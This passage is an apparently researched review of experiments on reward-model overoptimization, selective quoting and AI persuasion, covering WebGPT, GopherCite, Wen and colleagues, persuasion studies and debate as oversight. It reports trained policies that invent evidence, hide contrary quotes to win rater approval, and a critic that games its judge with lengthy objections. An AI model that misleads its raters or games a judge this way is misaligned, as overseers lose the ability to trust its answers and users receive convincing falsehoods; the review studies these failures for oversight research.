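The gold-model experiments measure how far the reward model departs from its labels. Gao and colleagues state that the experiments don't capture the gap between those labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If a reward model predicted those raters perfectly, E would be zero even though the hand wasn't holding the ball.

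The gold model was trained on human ratings and may have learned some of the raters' persuasive error. An answer that exploits such an error would score well with both models and would appear as an improvement in the experiment. Part of the rise in gold score could therefore be a rise in P.

The same curves could still describe verifiable support, with V in place of the gold score and raters' approval in place of the reward model's score. V would peak and fall only if raters made larger or more frequent errors in favour of weak answers as optimization made answers more unusual. Reward models do this because they learn from a limited set of examples. People might do it too, if optimization leads to one-sided evidence that they can't check. But they might grow suspicious of an answer that looks too good, and then V would keep rising.

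The reward model would also have to pass the raters' errors on to the policy. A weak reward model may select answers that no rater would find convincing, like the one about the tornado. The policy would need an evidence pool with convincing passages for weak answers, but Gao and colleagues' policies had no sources to quote. Finally, a gold model never changes, whereas people who learn that a quote was misleading may watch for others.

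Suppose these conditions hold, raters' approval follows the earlier best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, and V follows the same formula with a = 0.8 and b = 0.35. All four numbers are invented. P is the difference between the two curves.

| n | Gain in approval (V + P) | Gain in V | Gain in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
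| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.12 | 1.08 |

V peaks at n = 9, but approval keeps rising until n = 147. Developers who chose n by asking raters directly would pick 147 and lose more than half of the possible gain in support. Their checks would show no overoptimization, because the raters do prefer those answers.

Training the reward model on more comparisons could help show which error causes a decline in V. If E is the cause, the peak should move to a larger n. If P is the cause, the peak should stay where it is or move to a smaller n, because a more accurate reward model is also better at finding answers that raters overrate.

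Researchers could test this with three models instead of two. One judge would have access to the whole evidence pool and estimate V. A second judge would see only the answer and its quotes, and a reward model would learn from the second judge's choices. The difference between the two judges would estimate P, and the difference between the second judge and the reward model would give E. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judging with and without a rubric in a similar way, but their judges had no pool of sources to check for what an answer had left out.

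## Experiments with human raters judging answers and their evidence

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams had people judge answers along with real quotes, and both varied the number of samples. Raters liked the selected answers better, but neither team measured whether increasing only the number of samples also made the answers truer. Wen and colleagues later measured both approval and correctness, but their policies wrote arguments instead of attaching checked quotes, and other researchers dispute their training method.

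### WebGPT's approval from 1 sample to 64

Nakano and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the text browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Raters then compared ordinary answers from this policy with answers that best-of-n had selected from it. At n = 64, they preferred the selected answer 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected at n = 1, where there is nothing to select. A policy trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that raters preferred to the imitation policy's 58% of the time.

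On the reward model's scale, 68% corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points and 58% to about 0.32. Best-of-64 therefore increased approval more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did, with about 3 nats of KL divergence instead of 12. Using both together was hardly better than best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to choose from. They also note that their reward model was trained mainly on answers from the imitation policy and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

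Another of their explanations is that each sample runs its own searches, so 64 samples can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model can compare what they found "with the benefit of hindsight". The extra pages could include better support or a convincing quote for a weak answer. Either would raise approval, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also can't separate the effect of more samples from that of more sources, since raising n increased both.

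The validation reward model's accuracy over this range suggests that reward-model error (E) stayed small, but it is little evidence about persuasive error (P). The 68% could come entirely from better support, or partly from quotes that raters found more convincing than they should have. The five most active contractors provided about half of the data, so their habits may also have had a large influence.

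### How far WebGPT's other tests measured truth

In one test of WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues removed the quotes and references from its answers and hired new contractors to compare them with the highest-voted Reddit answers. They told the contractors to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers 69% of the time. A rater who runs their own searches has a chance of finding the failed supplement trials, so this setup should be less vulnerable to selective quoting. But the comparison was with Reddit users, who write in a different style and often put little effort into an answer. To measure the effect of selection on these raters, the team would have needed to show them selected and unselected answers from the same policy.

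On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, 75% of the best-of-64 model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The share that was both rose from the smallest WebGPT model to the largest, but the number of samples also rose, from 4 to 16 to 64, so either the larger model or the extra samples could explain the improvement. The result is still evidence against the idea that stronger selection always makes answers less true.

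The researchers also describe a failure on this test. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT began by saying that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The researchers attribute such answers to quotes from highly unreliable sources. WebGPT almost always tries to answer, so it has to find something to quote, and the web has pages that support wishful thinking. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to the same question.

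The team's test of question stance, reported in an appendix, used 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question, such as "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" They fact-checked the answers from all three models and marked an answer inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims.

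Questions that affirmed a false belief seemed to get inaccurate answers more often at every model size. But the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The researchers found no clear evidence that a question's stance changed how often the models refuted or affirmed a belief. The pattern in accuracy would fit a policy that searches for whatever the question assumes. It doesn't show that selection by approval caused this, because all three models used best-of-n and the test had no unselected answers for comparison.

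A smaller case study suggests that selection doesn't always favour the simpler answer. The researchers drew 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Most described a Western wedding, and only eight noted that there is no standard one. One of those eight got the highest approval score, though its caveat was only about American weddings. The case study covers only one uncontroversial question, but the reward model clearly didn't reject every qualified answer.

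### GopherCite's gains and their cost

Menick and colleagues asked raters to judge separately whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The researchers recruited raters whose judgments closely matched their own, and used a majority vote when reporting results by number of samples. The questions came from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people typed into Google. The table shows the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported.

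| Questions | Policy | First answer | Best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (n = 64) |
| Natural Questions | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 | Supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (n = 16) |

The gains are large even though the first column already reflects some selection, since the team trained the supervised policy only on answers that raters had marked plausible and supported. Each figure comes from 115 or 121 questions and has a 90% confidence interval of about 6 to 8 percentage points either way. The team highlighted n = 64 for Natural Questions and n = 16 for ELI5 because those settings did best when it compared different numbers of samples, so the highest figures are probably a little too high because of the optimizer's curse.

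On ELI5, the reinforcement-learned policy's answers were plausible less often as the number of samples grew. But the share of answers that were both plausible and supported was higher at n = 16 than for the first answer, so the quotes must have supported a larger share of the plausible answers. Part of the gain in support seems to have come from selecting answers that were better supported but answered the question less well. One of GopherCite's answers shows how this can happen. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible.

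The raters could see this decline, so it isn't evidence of persuasive error. They give a policy lower marks for plausibility when it avoids a hard question by answering an easy one. But they would probably give full marks for both plausibility and supporting evidence if it answered the question directly and left out the contrary trials.

The team also used the approval score to decide which questions GopherCite should decline. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its Natural Questions answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers were plausible and supported. The score therefore helps predict which answers raters will accept. But a threshold like this could make a system decline a question when the honest answer is "the evidence is mixed", and answer one when it has found a convincing quote for a false claim.

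### Wikipedia compared with the web

Menick and colleagues ran the supervised policy on Natural Questions with two evidence pools, one restricted to Wikipedia and one containing whatever Google returned.

| Evidence pool | First answer | Best of 64 | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 58.3% | 74.8% | 16.5 points |
| Web | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 points |

Web retrieval did worse than Wikipedia retrieval without selection but better with it. A wider pool of documents should produce this pattern if it makes the policy's answers more varied, because the typical answer can get worse while the best of 64 gets better. GopherCite's sampling method encourages such variety because it generates each answer from a single search result and cycles through the top results, so drawing more samples also brings in more documents.

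However, the confidence intervals overlap in both columns. If we treat the four percentages as independent, the gain from selection is 13.1 points larger on the web, with a standard error of about 8.6, so the difference could easily be chance. The two pools also contain different kinds of sources.

Even a reliable difference would only be a difference in how often raters approved answers. Natural Questions was built around Wikipedia articles, and the team kept only questions with a reference answer, so Wikipedia should usually contain what the policy needs. The extra approved answers from the web might be correct ones with clearer quotes, or wrong ones with convincing quotes.

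### The same correct answer with different quotes

Baselines in the GopherCite experiment show how much raters' approval can depend on the quote alone. Menick and colleagues paired the reference answers to the Natural Questions items with different passages from the Wikipedia article that contained the answer.

| Quote shown with the reference answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Paragraph chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |
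| Sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence | 3.5% |

The answer is the same in every row, so verifiable support (V) is the same too, but approval varies by 80 points. The raters were correctly following their instructions to judge whether *this* quote was enough to convince them. However, an approval score built on such judgments undervalues a correct answer with a poor quote, giving it a large negative P.

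The experiment has no matching rows for wrong answers, which would tell us more about selective quoting. Researchers could pair each question with a popular wrong answer, have one system attach a random quote and another attach the most convincing of 64 quotes, and compare how often raters accept the answer with each quote. That would measure positive P directly, without training a policy.

### Supported answers that are not true

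Menick and colleagues compared approval with truth on TruthfulQA. Raters first judged GopherCite's answers with their quotes. In a second test, raters judged the same answers without the quotes, but with a list of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset. Raters approved 59.3% of the answers in the first test, but rated only 22.4% truthful in the second, including truthful answers that were uninformative. So even if raters in the first test approved every truthful answer, they must also have approved untruthful ones amounting to 36.9% of the total, which is at least 47% of all the untruthful answers.

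Much of this comes from raters judging support loosely, not from cherry-picking. The quote in the Red Bull answer openly described "wings" as a slogan, so it hid no contrary evidence that would have changed a reader's mind. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters could see where both claims came from. Clearer instructions might fix loose judging, but they would not help a rater who doesn't know that four trials failed.

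The raters did reject an answer from a satirical page about palm reading, which told the user "you are a heartless pig".

GopherCite's answers were informative more often than the original Gopher model's (96.9% versus 82.2%) but truthful less often (22.4% versus 31.0%). The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because GopherCite also had different training, a search engine and quotes. The team tested only the supervised policy with 16 samples, so the data don't show whether the gap between approval and truth grows with the number of samples.

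### Approval of wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured that gap before and after reinforcement learning. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, chose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer, and wrote an argument for its choice.

The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. They could see the passage but had only three minutes. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters could look up a few details but couldn't read everything.

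In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. During training, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, but it counted as correct only if it passed all of them, 34 on average.

For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on human judgments of answers and arguments about such passages and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. They then had people judge answers the policy gave before and after training to 250 questions per setting. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings.

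| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the closest these experiments come to measuring P directly. The researchers calculated it only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The passage task had only one wrong option, so the policy gave the same wrong answer both times and only the argument changed. V was therefore constant, while approval rose by about 24 points. Each setting had roughly 100 such questions, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

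Under the task-specific reward, raters also rejected more correct answers. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the figures would mean that wrong approvals rose by 10.8 percentage points as a share of all answers, and wrong rejections by 4.8 points. In the other two settings, nearly all the additional errors were wrong approvals.

Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes on the passages before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. A few gullible raters don't account for it either, since 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, had a higher error rate after the policy was trained.

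Raters' comments suggest that training made the policy's arguments more consistent and its evidence more convincing. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, or supported its answer with irrelevant quotes. After training, some of its evidence was selective and some was invented, including economic statistics that persuaded a rater of a wrong answer about academic publishing. An unknown part of the 24 points therefore comes from invented evidence, which could not have been presented as quotes under GopherCite because its software blocks invented quotes.

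The coding task parallels selective evidence more closely. Some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests that a rater wrote for them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The rater saw real successes but could not know how many failures they had missed.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the original rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong answers more convincing, and that the choice of reward matters. On the passage task, though, the control also removed the incentive to write good explanations, and raters often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure".

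### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna and colleagues examined the code and argue that the passage task gave the policy little chance to learn the right answers. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the passage. A policy in this position can't earn more reward by answering correctly more often, only by improving its arguments.

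They reproduced the original pattern in the general-reward setting, where the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Their trained policies each chose a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

Next, they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it fell from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming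 experiment.

The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long source either. They still regard their result as an example of unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither the cut passages nor the reward model's missing text, and that developers would normally treat both as bugs. The objection about the cut passages is hard to answer, because the raters' lack of time is a reason to limit what the reward model sees, but not to hide the passage from the policy.

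The critique has gaps too. Its researchers did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three settings. When they reintroduced the missing-text fault into their new setup, accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, but the approval score still moves away from V if reward rises while accuracy stays at chance.

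The critique doesn't invalidate the finding that people approved the same wrong answers more often after training. It does cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce policies like these, and the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to what happens when a policy can read its sources. The dispute fits the theory of the optimizer's curse. A policy that can't find the right answer has little V to gain, and when the candidates hardly differ in V, P decides the winner.

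In systems that quote sources, the reward model normally sees the answer and its quotes but not the full sources, which is one of the disputed features. A realistic test for such systems would give the policy the full passage and the reward model only the argument and its checked quotes. The original experiment limited what both models could see, and the corrected one limited neither. If accuracy still rose to around 70% in this test, that would be good evidence that arguing for the truth is usually easier for a policy that has access to it.

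*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related experiment in which training on human feedback increased both approval and misleading language. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" became about 9.8% more frequent, and paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, about 4.1% more. Paltering is the closest of these to selective quoting, and it increased the least on that test. The experiment does not replicate the passage study, because it measures the kind of language a model uses, not whether people accept particular wrong answers.

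### Strength, truth and quotes in the same experiment

| Experiment | Optimization strength | Human approval measured | Truth measured separately | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT on ELI5 | n from 1 to 64 | Yes | No | Web quotes |
| WebGPT on TruthfulQA | n and model size together | No | Yes | Web quotes |
| GopherCite on Natural Questions and ELI5 | n up to 64 | Yes | No | One exact quote |
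| GopherCite on TruthfulQA | n = 16 only | Yes | Yes | One exact quote |
| Wen and colleagues | Before and after training | Yes | Yes | Arguments or programs |
| Chandna and colleagues | Throughout training | No | Yes | Arguments |

None of these experiments varied only optimization strength while measuring both approval and truth for answers with genuine quotes. GopherCite came close, because its raters judged answers to Natural Questions at several values of n, and those questions have reference answers. Researchers could mark each selected answer right or wrong and check whether raters approve more of the wrong ones as n grows.

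The original 115 questions would be too few for this. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, there would be 23 wrong answers at each n. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in raters' approval of wrong answers from 40% to 50%, with the usual 5% significance test, would require about 385 wrong answers at each n, or roughly 1,900 questions.

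## Experiments that select for persuasiveness itself

Some researchers have trained or filtered AI systems to change people's minds, with no reward for being right. Their experiments show how much this selection can change people's views, and several also measured how accuracy changed. They don't show that ordinary approval training does the same, because these systems had to defend whatever position the researchers gave them, while a rater in ordinary training can reward a system for switching to a better-supported answer.

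### Choosing the most persuasive reply at every turn

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest of these studies, reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Each participant outside the control group had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. These participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between them and the control group, which had no such conversation.

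The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies per turn in the second experiment, and 20 in the third. Participants saw the reply with the highest predicted effect, a method known as best-of-n sampling.

| Change to the system | Added persuasion (points) |
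|---|---|
| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Without selection, the open models moved people by 7.3 points and the commercial models by 9.8. Selection made the open models about a third more persuasive. With selection, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

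The researchers suggest that selection helped commercial models less because their replies varied less. This fits the earlier calculation for the normal case, in which the gain depends more on the spread among the candidates than on their number. Choosing among 20 candidates instead of 12 should increase the gain by only about 15%. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, and the researchers expect that choosing among replies to different prompts would work better.

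The largest effect in the table came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. This suggests that a developer's ordinary post-training can make a model considerably more persuasive. OpenAI did not disclose the training, so outsiders can't tell whether rewarding approval caused the effect.

### More claims, and a smaller share of them accurate

Across the eight prompts the team tested, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Reward-model selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At that rate, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model probably also selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

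Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. Selection reduced this share by 2.22 percentage points for the open models. Other changes reduced accuracy more. For example, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other prompts.

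The researchers then used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their combination of AI model, prompt and training.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures imply roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

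The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the team told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasion was also not positively related to the number of inaccurate claims after controlling for the total number of claims. A filter that removed every false claim might therefore preserve most of the persuasive effect.

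This kind of accuracy is not the same as verifiable support (V). A fact-checker would accept a description of the one favourable supplement trial as accurate, because the trial did find an improvement. The change in opinion also does not measure persuasive error (P), because some participants may have learned facts that justified changing their minds, and nobody established how much support each political position deserved.

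### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were instructed to rely on information as they argued for ten UK policy positions. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI models moved it.

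| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within one experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have reduced the lead by about a third, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

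The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage in the policy conversations depended on how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

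Accuracy, again measured by an automated fact-checker, varied widely between AI models. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion. Selecting for approval from such people would therefore do little to favor true claims.

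The researchers did not use best-of-n sampling on the AI's replies, so the experiment measures how well current models persuade when told to, not how much selection would add.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not prevent training on approval from selecting for persuasiveness, because raters usually score an answer soon after reading it.

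### One adviser or two opponents

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when somebody argues back, which nobody did in those conversations. They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection Wen and colleagues also used. The rater, or *judge*, saw the question and two possible answers but could not read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long.

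In *consultancy*, one AI adviser that had read the story argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In *debate*, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both formats had the same limit on total words.

To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers had the model write up to 32 versions of each one. GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story either, estimated how likely a judge would be to choose the answer after reading each version, and the system kept the version with the highest estimate. Because debaters wrote simultaneously, the estimate used a stand-in opponent that only insisted its own answer was right. For GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the gains levelled off after about 16 versions.

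Software searched the story for the exact text of each quote, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quote as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. As with GopherCite, this check catches invented passages but not omitted ones.

With 16 versions per argument, judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two opponents |
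|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also varied the strength of selection in experiments with AI judges. With one adviser, the judges' accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive, because selection helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. With two opposing advisers, accuracy rose.

There is less evidence about human judges. The main human test used 16 versions throughout. In a separate test with weaker models, single advisers misled people less and debates helped them less. These results agree with those for AI judges, but the models and questions also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of n.

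Khan and colleagues then read all 161 cases in which a person had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the errors made with one adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge could not get the key evidence out of it. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or it did not exist. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment, where many errors arose because advisers obscured the relevant evidence.

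People were wrong in 22% of the sessions with one adviser, so this kind of concealment contributed to errors in about 16% of all those sessions. If half the advisers defended the wrong answer, concealment worked for roughly a third of the advisers who had something to conceal. This is direct evidence that selective quoting can mislead people even when software has verified the quotes. It doesn't show how much best-of-16 selection added, because the researchers did not repeat the analysis without selection.

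In another test, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate when they saw quotes with arguments, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotes helped the side with the wrong answer.

### Why the same selection has opposite effects

Let q be the share of advisers who defend the correct answer. Let c be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and w the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. With one adviser:

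judge's accuracy = q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that selection raises c from 85% to 90% and w from 60% to 75%. When half the advisers are wrong, as in consultancy, the judge's accuracy falls from 62.5% to 57.5%. When only a tenth are wrong, accuracy rises from 80.5% to 83.5%. Accuracy stays the same when q = 75%.

So the fall in accuracy depends partly on how often the researchers made the adviser defend a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark. A deployed system normally chooses its own answer and may be right most of the time. But even then, people accept more of its wrong answers after selection for persuasiveness, and a user who gets one of those is worse off.

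In a debate, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides. Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure skill. If A is the rating of the side with the correct answer minus the rating of the other side, then:

probability that the judge chooses correctly = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, A and accuracy stay the same. Accuracy rises only if selection helps the correct side more, as it did in these debates. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and 88% to about 350.

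Other models may not give the truth such an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held, though their arguments for the other side could be more elaborate and of higher quality. A model that is mistaken about the evidence could therefore be most persuasive when defending a false position it believes.

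### Later tests of debate

Two later studies tested debate on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with sceptical views about COVID-19, debate's advantage over a single adviser was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

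*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a session with one adviser. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but that group started below chance and had more room to improve. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, which fits the percentages, the final difference between them was 8.9 points with a standard error of about 7.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The debate group also improved on related questions that the debate had not covered, but not significantly.

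AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read a document that the debaters could, but neither of these judges had that disadvantage. A judge who already knows most of the answers has less to gain from hearing an opposing debater and can still be persuaded to give up correct answers.

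These studies used debate only to help a judge, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it during reinforcement learning. One Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker Gemini model was the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge less reliable. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy close to its peak.

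Debate training peaked only about two points higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower optimization may explain part of its stability, but not its higher peak.

The critic introduced a new source of error: in early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by setting limits of up to 150 words on the criticisms, which also left less room for useful explanations. They describe three other studies from 2026 with mixed results. Wells and colleagues trained a critic that learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic helped but that optimizing it brought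 little further benefit. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

Debate may work less well as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debate and three other ways for a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

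### What an opponent can find and a judge can weigh

An opponent can supply evidence that the policy left out, even when neither the rater nor an exact-quote check would notice the omission. If a policy answers "yes" to the supplement question and quotes the favourable trial, an opponent can quote the four larger trials that failed. This reduces the policy's persuasive error, provided the rater understands why four larger trials count for more than a single small trial.

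This works only if the opponent can find the missing evidence. It can't quote trials that nobody published, and it may miss published ones if its searches return the same top results as the policy's. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both debaters could read the whole story, yet 67% of the errors in debates involved poor choices of quotes by the side with the correct answer. In 26% of the errors, quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer. The researchers leave open whether debate would work as well with a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

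When the evidence pool is large, the opponent can also find convincing quotes against *true* answers. The opponent then helps the rater little unless the rater can tell which quote is stronger.

The harm from false objections depends on how often the policy is right. In the earlier invented example, the rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones after selection. Suppose the opponent finds the missing evidence for 90% of the wrong answers, and the rater weighs it properly 80% of the time. The opponent then overturns 72% of the rater's mistaken approvals. Suppose the opponent also objects to every correct answer, and these objections succeed with probability h.

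| Share of answers that are correct | Mistaken approvals overturned (share of all answers) | Correct approvals lost | Opponent helps if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 45% × h | 60% |
| 90% | 5.4% | 81% × h | 6.7% |

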